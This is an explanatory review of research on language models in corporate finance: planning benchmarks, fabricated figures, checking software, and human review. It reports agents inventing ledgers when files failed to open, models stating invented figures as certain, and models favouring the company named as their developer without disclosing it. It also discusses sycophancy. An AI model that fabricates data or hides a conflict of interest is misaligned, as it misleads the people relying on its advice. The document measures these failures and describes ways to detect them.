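The models usually obeyed the limits, and 60 of their 65 plans were valid. The most common fault was moving too little money, which the program found in 21 plans. This was not mainly caution in dangerous situations, since the fault appeared in 10 of the 15 plans for the three scenarios classed as easy, where the evidence pointed clearly one way.

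However, Dai and colleagues set the acceptable ranges themselves, and they penalised moving too little money between units more heavily than moving too much. They cite a McKinsey analysis of 1,600 companies in which those that moved more of their investment between units created more value. The analysis doesn't prove that moving money caused the gains, because a company with a promising new business has both a reason to move money and a good chance of growing.

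One case shows how debatable the scoring can be. A company had enough cash for 8.2 months and debt of 3.1 times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The marketing chief wanted to move 20% to 25% of the company's investment into a growing unit. The finance chief warned that a large shift could lead the lenders to carry out a review, and the technology chief thought the unit couldn't absorb more than six percentage points yet.

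Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the marketing chief's advice, moved 21% and scored 54 out of 100. Dai and colleagues call this capture by a single adviser, and it is a risk when one department's argument is more vivid than the others. But the two highest-scoring plans, at 85 and 82, moved 12% and 14%, which is also well above the technology chief's limit unless much of the money went elsewhere. Nemotron moved 6%, within the limit, and scored 61 for being too cautious, though many CFOs would probably defend its plan.

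In another case, a unit that had received extra money in earlier rounds lost 35% of its potential market. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved only 3% of the money away from the unit, while Qwen-Plus moved 22% and got the best score. A finance team that gives a model last year's board papers could have the same problem, since the model may treat an old plan as a commitment.

Nobody gave these scenarios to human executives, so we can't tell from a score of 70 whether a model does better or worse than an executive would. Each model had one attempt per scenario, and all five models were small or old by mid-2026. The published averages also don't match the scores for individual scenarios. Gemma comes first in the summary, but averaging the individual scores puts GPT-OSS-20B first and moves Claude from fourth to last. The rankings are therefore not a sound basis for choosing a model.

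### What a simulation can show about a real decision

In a simulation, unlike in a real company, researchers can repeat a decision under the same rules, which helps them separate bad judgement from bad luck. They can also let a simulated company fail without hurting anyone.

But a simulation allows only the decisions its designers included. In EnterpriseArena, the CFO can't reduce new lending, cut costs or chase late payers, all of which a real CFO short of cash would try. GPT-5.4 wrote in one month that it had no direct control over growth. The simulated CFO also has to choose between closing the books and raising money, which a real one would not. In both benchmarks, the model decides alone. In a company, it would usually make a recommendation that a CFO could reject, and neither benchmark measures how often that happens.

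The 16% survival rate therefore doesn't estimate how often a model would ruin a real business, and stronger models have appeared since March 2026. The recorded mistakes are better evidence, because relying on last month's cash balance or asking for money too late to receive it would be wrong under almost any rules.

The evidence that models do too little is weaker. The tendency appears in both benchmarks, but both reward action. It would seem prudent in a company that should leave things alone.

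### When the model cannot reach the data

Advice can also go wrong because the model never obtained the records it needed. *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025), a master's dissertation, tested an agent using GPT-4o on twelve tasks that a wealth manager's assistant might do, including adding up a client's assets, preparing a tax summary and checking who should benefit from a trust. The agent had to find files in a document store and a customer database, and deliver some results by chat.

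The model often received a login page or an error message instead of a file. Sometimes it then made up a ledger or a set of balances and carried on. This is particularly dangerous for advice because the report may look complete and its calculations may be correct, so a reviewer who only checks the sums would find nothing wrong.

Milsom ran every task with two versions of the instructions. The brief version described the result he wanted. The detailed version gave the file locations, the steps and the exact form of the output, and sometimes forbade made-up data. The detailed instructions raised the share of checks passed from 49% to 69% and the number of fully completed tasks from two to four. The agent passed one of five checks on adding up a client's assets with the brief instructions, and all five with the detailed ones. The results didn't change on the three tasks that depended most on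 messages and coordination.

The improvement may come more from easier access to the files than from clearer wording, because the detailed version also pointed the agent to local copies. The study used an old model, GPT-4o, and only twelve tasks. It still supports having the software stop with an error message when a file fails to open, a simple precaution that prevents the agent from continuing without the file.

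Models also invented figures with confidence in a larger test of 1,000 questions. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *FINTRUST*, deleted the numbers needed to answer questions about company accounts. The eleven models they tested still gave a figure and called it certain in 16% to 38% of cases. DeepSeek-R1, for example, said it was certain that the proceeds of a bond issue were 690,000, when the deleted figure was 1,135,629. Advice on borrowing based on the invented number would understate what the company had raised by 39%.

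### Whose interest does the advice serve?

FinTrust, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, also tests whether models act as a fiduciary must, by putting the client's interests first and disclosing any conflict of interest. Each model received several months of share prices and social media posts about two companies and had to say which had better prospects. Company A's shares later rose and company B's fell.

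The models also received a system prompt, an instruction that a tool's supplier places before the user's question and that the user usually can't see. The prompt named either company A or company B as the model's developer. Half of the versions also included an instruction to be aware of transparency when giving investment suggestions.

Most models shifted towards company B when the system prompt named B as their developer. Their explanations rarely mentioned the connection, with rates ranging from 0.46% for Fin-R1 to 14.1% for DianJin-R1. For DianJin-R1 and three others, Hu and colleagues counted mentions in the model's reasoning, which a user may never see.

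Telling models to be transparent made matters worse, since they then chose company A even less often. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 chose company A under three of the four system prompts. It switched to B only when B was its developer and the prompt mentioned transparency, and it attributed that choice to price trends and interest in healthcare shares.

The choice changed when only the developer's name had changed, which is evidence of bias. Choosing B was not necessarily bad advice, though, because nobody could have known which share would rise, and models predict share prices only slightly better than chance. The disclosure rates are harder to interpret because the models had to answer with a choice and a concise reason, which left little room for disclosure. The example Hu and colleagues publish also calls for "transparency" without telling the model to name its developer, and a clearer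 instruction might have worked better. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier.

A finance team could meet this problem if it asks a bank's assistant whether to refinance with that bank, or a software supplier's assistant whether to renew the contract. The team can replace the names with labels such as "Lender 1" and "Lender 2" and see whether the recommendation changes. This won't reveal every bias, since the terms of an offer may identify the bank.

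### Does the advice follow the user's preference?

A model may also favour the answer the user seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. FinTrust doesn't measure this, because the interest involved in its test was the supplier's, not the user's. But it shows that a fact with no bearing on a company's prospects can change a recommendation, and a CFO's stated wish could plausibly do the same. The wording of a request can also matter for other reasons, as it did in Kim and colleagues' earnings forecasts.

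A team can test for sycophancy with its own data. It could give the model the same ledger and budget in every run and ask whether to buy the machine, saying in half the runs that the CFO is keen to buy and in the other half that the CFO is reluctant. Each run should start in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence it. Suppose the model recommends buying in nine of ten runs when the CFO is keen and two of ten when the CFO is reluctant. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so the team would have good evidence that the model was following the CFO's wishes.

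The added sentence must not contain new information about the company. "I'd like to buy it" expresses a wish and should not affect the answer. "We can accept a balance of £150,000 until February" changes a constraint, so a good adviser would change the recommendation. Many real requests mix wishes and constraints. A CFO who wants an independent view should therefore state the objective and the limits but leave out the preferred answer.

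## How can software catch wrong or invented figures?

Ordinary software can catch many of these errors without a second language model by comparing each figure with its source, redoing each calculation and testing whether the totals agree. These checks raise few false alarms if the team sets them up carefully, but they can't detect a cost recorded in the wrong account. Statistical methods, such as asking a model the same question several times, can check claims that no fixed rule covers. In tests on financial documents in 2026, though, most of these methods either missed many errors or flagged a lot of correct work.

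### Tracing figures to their source

An automated tie-out requires the tool to attach a source link to every figure. The link should identify the file and its version, the cell or ledger account, the company, the period and the unit. The software then opens the linked source, reads the value with its row and column headings, and compares them with the sentence containing the figure.

The software must open the cited source and check the figure against it, because a model can get the citation wrong as well as the number. In the FinBalance test, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for about half of its otherwise correct journal entries. The software must also convert units and round before comparing figures, as FAITH's scoring program did. The same amount may appear as 1,204,300 in a ledger, 1,204 in a table headed "£000" and £1.2 million in the commentary.

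Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, measured how well a fairly crude version of this matching works. They had Mistral-7B, an old and small model, summarise 240 financial texts, 160 of them synthetic and 80 from real annual reports. Versions of the model with extra financial training summarised the same texts. A program then searched the summaries for amounts and claims that the source did not support. Two people checked the program's work on a sample, and these rates cover the 110 to 142 summaries on which they agreed:

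| Unsupported statement | Example | Missed by the program | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 1.1% | 13.0% |
| Amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 46.6% | 3.8% |
| Claim without a number | "maintained stable debt levels" | 45.7% | 12.0% |

Six of the seven false alarms in the first row were amounts that the original model had copied correctly. The program failed to match them to the source because of their format, and better conversion should fix this problem.

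The 46.6% in the second row probably makes the program look worse than it is. Nearly all of those misses came from texts that contained no amounts. For these texts, the versions with financial training almost always invented an amount with a currency, and the program had probably already flagged many of the same amounts under the first row. The third row shows a real weakness, because even the two people often disagreed about which vague claims the source supported. All three rates leave out the cases on which the two people disagreed, so the program would probably do worse on a full set.

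### Recalculating a margin

Recalculation means computing a stated figure again, in code, from its inputs. Suppose an invented company's ledger shows revenue of £120,000 and cost of sales of £78,000, which leaves a gross profit of £42,000. Gross margin is gross profit divided by revenue, so the ledger gives 42 ÷ 120, or 35%. A model could go wrong in three ways:

| What happened | Stated margin | Recalculation | Tie-out of the inputs |
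|---|---|---|---|
| The model divided gross profit by cost | 53.8% | Fails | Passes |
| The model used last year's revenue, £104,000 | 25.0% | Passes | Fails |
| The ledger has £6,000 of freight in the wrong account | 35.0% | Passes | Passes |

The 53.8% is the mark-up on cost, not the margin. Code that only repeated the model's division, 42 ÷ 78, would get 53.8% again and accept the figure. The code therefore has to take its formula from a list of definitions that the finance team has approved.

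The arithmetic is correct for last year's revenue of £104,000, since subtracting the £78,000 cost leaves £26,000, or 25% of revenue. But the tie-out fails because the cell for this year's revenue holds £120,000.

In the last case, the company's policy treats freight on incoming goods as a cost of sales, but somebody recorded £6,000 of it as an administrative expense. The correct cost of sales is £84,000, so gross profit is £36,000 and the margin is 30%. The stated 35% is wrong even though it matches the ledger and uses the right formula. Operating profit is the same either way, so adding up the income statement doesn't expose the error. A rule could flag any bill from a known haulier recorded outside cost of sales, but it couldn't determine how to treat a new type of contract.

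Recalculation also needs a tolerance for rounding. A margin reported as 35.0% could be anything from 34.95% to 35.05%. The software should accept any result in that range, but a wider tolerance lets real errors through.

### Testing whether the statements agree

Accounts contain many relationships that must hold. Assets equal liabilities plus equity. The profit on the income statement is also the first line of many cash flow statements, and the closing cash on the cash flow statement should match the cash on the balance sheet. This year's opening balances should equal last year's closing balances, unless the company has restated them.

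FinVerBench, Panda's benchmark from May 2026, measures how many errors such rules catch. It uses the machine-readable accounts that 43 large American companies filed with the securities regulator. Panda made 1,942 faulty sets of accounts by changing one number in each by 0.5% to slightly over 20%, and kept one unchanged set for each company.

A program with 15 fixed rules caught 52.8% of the errors and flagged none of the unchanged accounts. It caught every error that broke a link between two statements, but only 31% of the errors in sums within a statement and 14% of the inconsistencies between years. At the tightest tolerance, the size of an error made almost no difference to whether the program caught it, because a rule catches any breach of the relationship it covers and misses all other errors.

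Panda then raised the number of rules to 30. The program caught every error, but it also flagged every unchanged set of accounts. One of the new rules equated capital spending with total cash used for investing, although that total also includes acquisitions and purchases of securities. The filings data did not show those items separately, so a correct statement broke the rule.

The 15 rules raised no false alarms, but the unchanged accounts were bound to pass because Panda had discarded companies whose data did not reconcile and had calculated some missing totals from the other figures. A finance team's records will be messier, but the team has the full ledger and can write exact rules for relationships that an outsider can only approximate.

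A wide tolerance is a poor way to avoid false alarms because it also lets real errors pass. When Panda allowed differences of up to 5%, the 15 rules caught only 21.5% of the errors. A tolerance of one unit of rounding, such as £1,000 in accounts shown in thousands, allows only much smaller differences.

### Keeping facts and arithmetic outside the model

A tool can also prevent many errors by never letting the model write a number. Panda describes a 2026 proposal by Agand for a "fact ledger", a fixed store of figures outside the model that does the arithmetic instead of the model. A finance team could use a ledger like this.

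The software copies approved figures from the accounting system into a table and gives each one an identifier, such as "revenue, March 2026, UK". The model reads the question and the table, selects the figures and approved formula it needs, and drafts the text with identifiers in place of numbers. Ordinary code then looks up the figures, does the calculation and inserts the results. Every figure comes with a link to its source, because the code fetched it from a known place.

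Such a design rules out a misplaced decimal or an invented amount, unless the model writes digits in the text itself, which a simple search can block. The model can still pick March when the question was about April, choose the wrong formula, or write that costs "rose" when they fell. The software can catch a wrong verb by comparing it with the sign of the change, but it can't check a claim about the cause. The system that Parekh and colleagues built for fixed deposits also did every calculation outside the model, and it still got 4.5% of them wrong.

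The code should also stop when an input is missing. Each formula can have a list of required inputs. Gross margin, for example, needs revenue and cost of sales for the same company, month and currency. If the March cost of sales is missing, the tool should report "no cost of sales for March" and produce no margin. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark built on Korean financial conversations, distinguishes between inventing an answer when the documents contain none and misusing documents that contain one.

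Li and Liu's results on 120 texts without currency amounts show why this rule is useful. The program flagged a currency amount in 0.8% of the original model's summaries, in 96.7% after the model was trained on financial language, and in 90.0% after further training that included calculations. One text said only that data-centre revenue had risen 142%. Both trained versions reported revenue of $1.3 billion and replaced the 142% with growth of between 11% and 14%.

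The trained versions had learned stock phrases. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the summaries by the version with calculation training, whatever the source described. A team can look for this by searching a month's output for the same amount in unrelated documents. An even simpler rule is that if the source contains no amounts, any amount in the summary needs an explanation. (The abstract of the paper says that this version invented currency amounts in 98% of all its summaries, but the detailed results give 90.8%.)

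### Asking a model to check the accounts

A language model might find inconsistencies that nobody has written a rule for. Panda tested this on 105 sets of accounts, 62 with a planted error and 43 without. Each model received a checklist of common accounting relationships and an instruction to ignore small rounding differences. These are the results for some of the 14 complete runs:

| Checker | Errors caught | Correct accounts flagged |
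|---|---|---|
| 15 fixed rules | 51.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Five more models also flagged all the accounts, including the correct ones, which makes their 100% detection rate worthless. One of them was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer version of the only model with a perfect score.

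Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score was partly due to a flaw in the test. Changing $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in accounts that otherwise use whole millions. When Panda rounded the planted errors, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 79.0% of them and again raised no false alarms. That is a good result, but the test included only 43 correct sets of accounts, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 8%.

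The other models' arithmetic was mostly right. GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The missing $16.8 billion was other current assets that the shortened accounts did not list. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 came from real but harmless differences like this one.

Panda's instructions probably contributed, because the checklist gave simplified formulas for subtotals. Panda also wrote a version that tells models not to assume the visible lines are complete, but did not use it in the comparison. The GPT-5 models also had to work without tools. The results therefore don't show that current models are bad checkers in general. A team should still test any checker on correct accounts as well as faulty ones, and give it complete accounts or tell it what is missing.

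### Why repeated agreement can mislead

Software can also ask the model the same question several times and treat the answer as unreliable if the results differ. This works for random errors, but it fails when the model tends to repeat a mistake, such as reading the wrong row or using the wrong formula, because every attempt uses the same model, documents and question. If a model misreads a table the same way 95% of the time, eight attempts will all agree on the wrong answer 66% of the time.

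*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) measured how often this happens. Three open models, each with 8 to 9 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA, a set of calculation questions about American company filings. For each question, a model gave one main answer, then eight more at a setting that lets answers vary. Wang called the main answer confident if all eight others were within 2% of it.

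Between 15% and 23% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Wang's counts also show how well a simple rule would have worked, namely to flag every answer that was not unanimous:

| Model | All answers that were wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 38% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 56% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 87% | 50% |

The rule would have missed 62% of Qwen's errors, and 19% of Qwen's answers were unanimous and wrong. If each of its nine attempts had been wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, all nine would have been wrong on about two questions in 100,000. The rule caught most of Llama's errors only because Llama's answers varied so much, and half of Llama's correct answers would have needed checking too.

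Comparing answers from different models helps catch errors only if the models make different mistakes. In MBABench-2.0, seven agents gave the same balance when the question asked for a movement, meaning the change over a period. Disagreement between models is a good reason to check a figure, but a figure they agree on still needs to be checked against its source.

### Signals inside the model

Wang also looked for signs of a wrong answer that take less computation than generating eight extra answers. One is the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. Another is the model's response when it is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true or false. A third requires access to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it writes. Wang trained a simple statistical classifier, called a probe, to tell from these activations whether an answer was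 right.

Wang scored each signal by the chance that a random wrong answer looks more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Among the unanimous FinQA answers, the best low-compute signal scored between 0.55 and 0.62, depending on the model, while the probe scored between 0.70 and 0.77.

The gain is real but smaller than a comparison with 0.5 suggests. In a pilot, a probe still scored about 0.63 when trained on a copy of Qwen with random internal settings, which held no information about finance or language. Probes therefore partly detect surface features of the text, such as its length or wording, which might not be useful warnings elsewhere.

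A team could use the probe's score to decide which answers to check first. The 20% of answers that the probe rated most suspicious would include 45% of Qwen's errors, 44% of Gemma's and 38% of Llama's. Selecting the same share of answers by each model's judgement of its own answers would capture 37%, 32% and 36% of the errors, and selecting at random would capture 20%. For Qwen, about a third of the answers the probe selected would be correct, or roughly 9% of all its correct answers.

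The probe's advantage was largest for wrong signs and for calculation errors, in which the model had the right inputs but got the wrong result. Recalculation from an approved formula already catches most of these. The advantage was smaller when the model had chosen the wrong inputs, and there was no consistent advantage for errors of scale. (Wang's marking accepted many differences of scale, such as 0.35 for 35%, so only a few counted as errors.)

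A probe is also hard to deploy. The company must run the model itself, because suppliers of online models don't normally reveal the models' internal activations. Moving a probe between FinQA and TAT-QA, a set of questions about tables in annual reports, cut its score by 0.07 to 0.16, often to below that of the signals that take little compute. A team would therefore need hundreds or thousands of answers already marked right or wrong for each type of task. Wang did not test large models, free-text answers or models that reason at length, so the rates may not apply to the tools most finance teams buy.

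### A second model with the source document

A separate model can also check an answer against its source. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for testing such checkers on company filings. It pairs faithful and unfaithful answers to the same question and places the relevant passage at the start, middle or end of a document of up to 30,000 tokens. Checkers did worse as the documents grew longer.

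*Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out a weakness in *PHANTOM*. The unfaithful answers average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0, so a checker could score well by distrusting long answers without reading the source. Most of the unfaithful answers also contain the same general type of error: they misstate what the document says.

Chen and colleagues therefore wrote new answers from *PHANTOM*'s material in nine categories, with 454 attempts in each. A separate check confirmed that 3,654 of the 4,086 answers contained an error. A language model acting as the detector then missed these shares of them:

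| Planted error | Missed |
|---|---|
| Invented regulatory requirement | 5.3% |
| Wrong number | 6.8% |
| Wrong date or period | 11.1% |
| Wrong company or other name | 17.6% |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% |
| Error in reasoning | 38.2% |
| Error in the style of the original benchmark | 46.8% |

The table leaves out two categories, with miss rates of 23.6% and 28.5%. The detector was good at spotting a changed number in an otherwise faithful answer. In most categories, it did worse on answers that differed more from the correct one. Document length made no measurable difference.

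The detector's overall accuracy was 80.2%, but a program that flagged every answer would have scored 89%, because 89% of the answers contained an error. The published accuracy and miss rates imply that the detector wrongly flagged only about 13 of the 431 answers without an error, or 3%. But those 431 answers were meant to contain errors and didn't, so they may not resemble ordinary correct work. The paper also reports that the same detector was perfectly accurate on wrong dates, which conflicts with the 11.1% in the table.

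Chen and colleagues raised the detector's accuracy to 95.6% with a new prompt that splits the task into two steps, first deciding whether an answer contains an error and then identifying its type. However, the prompt also includes the correct answer. A finance team that had the correct answer could compare it with the model's answer directly, so the 95.6% doesn't predict how well the detector would work on new reports.

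Access to the source seems to help models catch errors. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026) found that models spotted altered financial text much better when they could compare it with the original than when they saw the altered text alone. However, Chen and colleagues describe another benchmark in which adding unreliable extracted facts made most detectors worse, partly because models relied more on those facts than on the text itself.

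Simply telling a model to recheck its work is less promising. Long, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *FinLFQA* that repeated revision improved financial answers only when the model received outside feedback. Software can give that feedback in a message such as "the cell for March revenue holds £120,000, not £104,000". The message should name the failed check without telling the model to make the totals agree, because some models in FinBalance became worse at reporting contradictions after such feedback.

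### Why rare errors make false alarms costly

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common errors are, as well as on the detector. The share of alarms that point to a real error is:

real alarms ÷ all alarms = (e × d) ÷ [(e × d) + (1 − e) × f]

Here e is the share of figures that are wrong, d is the share of wrong figures that the detector catches, and f is the share of correct figures that it flags.

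Suppose a detector catches 90% of errors and also flags 10% of correct figures. If 30% of the figures are wrong, as with Qwen's answers, 79% of the flagged figures are wrong. If only 1% are wrong, a report pack with 1,000 figures contains 10 errors. The detector catches nine of them but also flags 99 correct figures, so only 8% of the flagged figures are wrong. At five minutes per flagged figure, a reviewer spends more than eight hours checking figures that are correct.

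Wang's results look less useful when adjusted in the same way. Of the 5% of Qwen's unanimous answers that the probe rated most likely to be wrong, 79% were wrong, but so were about 23% of all the unanimous answers. If the overall error rate were 2% and the probe otherwise worked equally well, only about one in five of the answers it flagged would be wrong.

When errors are rare, reducing false alarms can help more than raising the detection rate. A detector that catches half of the errors and flags 1% of correct figures would raise about 15 alarms in the same pack, five of them real. A reviewer could check those in little more than an hour, but the detector would miss the other five errors.

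For the same reason, if tie-outs and recalculation run first and remove many errors, a smaller share of the later statistical alarms will be real. The team should therefore test the statistical detector on documents that have already passed these exact checks. It can plant known errors in copies of old reports and count how many the detector finds, then count the false alarms on reports known to be correct. If the detector raises no false alarms on about 300 correct figures, that is reasonable evidence that its false-alarm rate is below 1%.

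### Matching the check to the error

No single check covers every type of error, but exact checks cover most of the ones that leave a trace in the records:

| Error | Best software check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Invented figure | Source link and tie-out | A made-up number that matches an unrelated cell, if the check ignores headings |
| Wrong period or company | Tie-out that includes headings | A source table with a wrong heading |
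| Wrong scale or sign | Tie-out after converting units | The same error in the source |
| Arithmetic slip | Recalculation | A difference within the tolerance |
| Wrong formula | Recalculation from an approved definition | A ratio that has no approved definition |
| Missing input | A list of required inputs that stops the calculation | An old or placeholder value in the field |
| Statements that disagree | Rules linking totals, statements and years | A relationship that no rule covers |
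| Unsupported explanation | A second model with the source documents | Plausible reasoning that the documents do not support |
| Wrong accounting policy | Rules for known cases | Any case that needs judgement |

Repeated sampling and internal probes rank answers by how suspicious they seem. They don't have a row because they don't look for a particular error. They are most useful for answers that have no source cell or approved formula, though even there an answer that doesn't seem suspicious can still be wrong, and the ranking only gives a reason to look at the ones that do.

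The last two rows are the hardest to automate. Chen and colleagues' detector missed more than a third of the reasoning errors, and none of the four detection studies tested whether software can find a cost in the wrong account. Yet applying the wrong rule or basis was the most common fault among the strongest models in APEX-Accounting. In the margin example, correcting the 35% requires a freight invoice and the company's accounting policy, and software that compares the report only with the ledger doesn't check either.

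## How well do people check a model's answer?

People who consult a language model tend to move towards its answer, so its accuracy affects theirs. In one experiment, executives forecast a share price less accurately after consulting ChatGPT than before. In another, accountants with AI assistance classified transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. Neither experiment shows that people reliably catch a model's errors. The errors that remain after automatic checks are mostly errors of judgement, such as a cost recorded in the wrong account. Reviewers can easily miss these if they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny.

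### Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, a Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) describe an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. Çelebi (2025) explains the procedure in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. Each participant saw a recent price chart for Nvidia, a chip maker whose shares had risen steeply with demand for AI, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned half the participants to discuss the share in small groups. The other half consulted ChatGPT and were told not to talk to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

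| | After consulting ChatGPT | After talking to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the forecast | +$5.11 | −$2.20 |
| Accuracy, compared with the first forecast | Worse | Better |
| Forecasts with decimals, the measure of overconfidence | More common | Less common |

The first row is the firmest result. The two groups started with similar expectations, and the people who consulted ChatGPT were chosen at random, so the $7.31 gap between the groups' revisions probably comes from whom or what they consulted. Çelebi reports the direction of the other two changes but not their size.

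The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence, because it depends on what Nvidia's shares did next. If both groups had begun with an average forecast of $140, the ChatGPT group would have moved to $145.11 and the peer group to $137.80. A price of $130 a month later would mean that the peers had improved their average forecast and the ChatGPT group had made theirs worse. A price of $150 would mean the opposite. Nearly 300 people forecasting one share aren't 300 independent tests, since the same price movement affects the accuracy of many forecasts at once.

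Decimals are also a doubtful measure of confidence. A participant who forecast $143.27 rather than $143 could have copied the 27 cents from ChatGPT without feeling any surer. Asking participants for a range they were 80% sure would contain the price would have been a better test.

Parra-Moyano and his co-authors offer several explanations. ChatGPT may have projected the past rise forward, its detailed answers may have impressed the executives, and peers may have moderated one another because nobody wanted to look naive. All are plausible, but an experiment with two groups can't separate them. They also recommend getting a first assessment from the model and then debating it as a team. Neither group did both, so the advice is untested.

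### Would other forecasts suffer in the same way?

The experiment used one share, a one-month horizon and a version of ChatGPT without live market data. However, other evidence suggests the optimism wasn't limited to Nvidia. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave language models past returns and price charts and asked for short-term forecasts. Individual shares tend to reverse their recent movements, but the models forecast that trends would continue. Their forecasts were too optimistic overall, and their ranges were too narrow.

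In a talk on this research, Clifton Green reported that rewording the request reduced the bias only modestly, although the models could explain the relevant ideas from behavioural finance (summarised in Markus' Academy, *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, 2026). A CFO who asks the model to "avoid extrapolating" should therefore not assume that it has.

Monthly sales usually follow their own past more closely than share prices do, so extending a trend is a more reasonable way to forecast sales. But in simulations by Chen, Green and colleagues, the models over-extrapolated most when a series was least persistent, meaning its past was a poor guide to its future. A finance team should be most suspicious of a model's forecast for income such as one-off project fees, where three good months may do little to predict the next.

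Colleagues aren't a dependable standard of accuracy either. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) collected sales forecasts from more than 6,000 American firms over five years and paid them for accuracy. The firms, especially the smaller ones, still forecast very badly, with predictable errors and too much certainty. The peer groups in the Nvidia experiment may have done well partly because cautious forecasts happened to be closer to the result.

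An older experiment involved work closer to that of a finance team. According to Fortune (2023), researchers gave two kinds of task to more than 750 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), only some of whom used GPT-4. Consultants with GPT-4 did 40% better than those without it at inventing and marketing a new product, but 23% worse at diagnosing a fictitious company's problems from performance data and an interview transcript. The study has since passed peer review and appeared in *Organization Science* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026). GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well solve the same problem, but users still have to recognise which tasks a model does badly.

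### Accountants who use AI in their daily work

Choi and Xie (2024), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, registered a study of how AI changes ordinary accounting work. They partnered with a company that sells AI-based accounting software, which can classify transactions, summarise contracts and flag anomalies. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, they analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms and surveyed 277 accountants. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, dates the surveys to November 2024 and March 2025. These were the main differences between accountants who used AI and those who did not:

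| Measure | With AI |
|---|---|
| Clients supported per week | 55% more |
| Working time spent on data entry | 8.5 percentage points less for heavy users, or about 3.5 hours a week |
| Number of different ledger accounts used | 12% more |
| Time to close the month | 7.5 days less |

The last row means closing the books about two weeks after month-end instead of three. That is a large difference, but it may not all be due to AI, because the firms chose whether to use it, as Choi and Xie acknowledge in the registration. Well-organised firms may adopt new software sooner and also close their books faster. Nearly all the surveyed accountants also used the partner company's software, and only about 10% of them, or some 28 people, used AI daily.

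A ledger can become more detailed without becoming more accurate. If an accountant moves £6,000 of incoming freight from "administrative expenses" to a new account called "administrative freight", the ledger has more detail, but the cost is still in the wrong place because it belongs in cost of sales.

In an experiment, Choi and Xie assigned AI assistance to accountants at random. Those with assistance finished faster and put more transactions in the right account. This is better evidence on accuracy than data from firms that chose for themselves whether to use AI, though the experiment was a pilot.

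Even a clear gain in accuracy would not show that the accountants were checking. Suppose an accountant working alone classifies 80% of transactions correctly and the software gets 90% right. An accountant who accepts every suggestion will improve from 80% to 90% without catching any of the software's errors. One who catches half of them and never overrules a correct suggestion will reach 95%. To measure checking, researchers have to look at what people do when the suggestion is wrong.

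In the field data, the software attached a confidence score to its suggestions. MIT Sloan quotes the researchers' concern that accountants tended to follow the software even on uncertain transactions. Experience seemed to help. According to Stanford GSB, senior accountants stepped in when the score fell, while junior staff more often accepted suggestions that the software had marked as uncertain. CFO Dive quotes the researchers as saying that less experienced accountants may also make too little use of good suggestions.

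More experienced accountants also used the software for different tasks. An increase of one standard deviation in experience was associated with 6% more use for classifying transactions and 3% less for accruals, which need more judgement. The differences are modest, and experience may not be the cause. For example, experienced accountants may have different clients.

Even an experienced reviewer who checks only answers with low confidence scores will miss errors with high scores, such as the wrong answers that a model gave every time in the repeated-sampling tests.

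### Looking for planted errors

A more direct test is to give people documents with known errors and count how many they find. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from BCG did this with managers in finance and human resources. Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered the design in January 2026. Each participant reviewed documents from one field, such as budgets for finance, in varying order. Everyone in a field saw the same documents with the same errors, and only the supposed author differed. One group believed that an AI tool had written the drafts, another believed that a human employee had, and a third believed that the author was "ALEX-3, an AI employee" whom they supervised.

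In a study described by Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, 1,261 managers had 20 minutes to check five documents, and the researchers obtained 813 reliable responses. Overall, whether a document was attributed to an AI tool or a person made no statistically significant difference to how carefully managers checked it.

The exception was managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, about 23% of the sample. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that these managers found about 16% fewer errors when the author was called an "AI employee" than when it was called an "AI tool". They were also more likely to ask someone else to check the work. Wiles thinks they had stopped seeing the output as their own, much as someone who gives a spreadsheet a person's name might start blaming it for its mistakes.

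If 23% of the 813 usable responses came from such companies, each of the three groups had only about 60 of these managers, so this result is easy to overstate. A difference in one subgroup can also arise by chance when researchers look at several. BCG's summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports the drop as 18% for managers in general, which doesn't fit the overall result that Krass describes.

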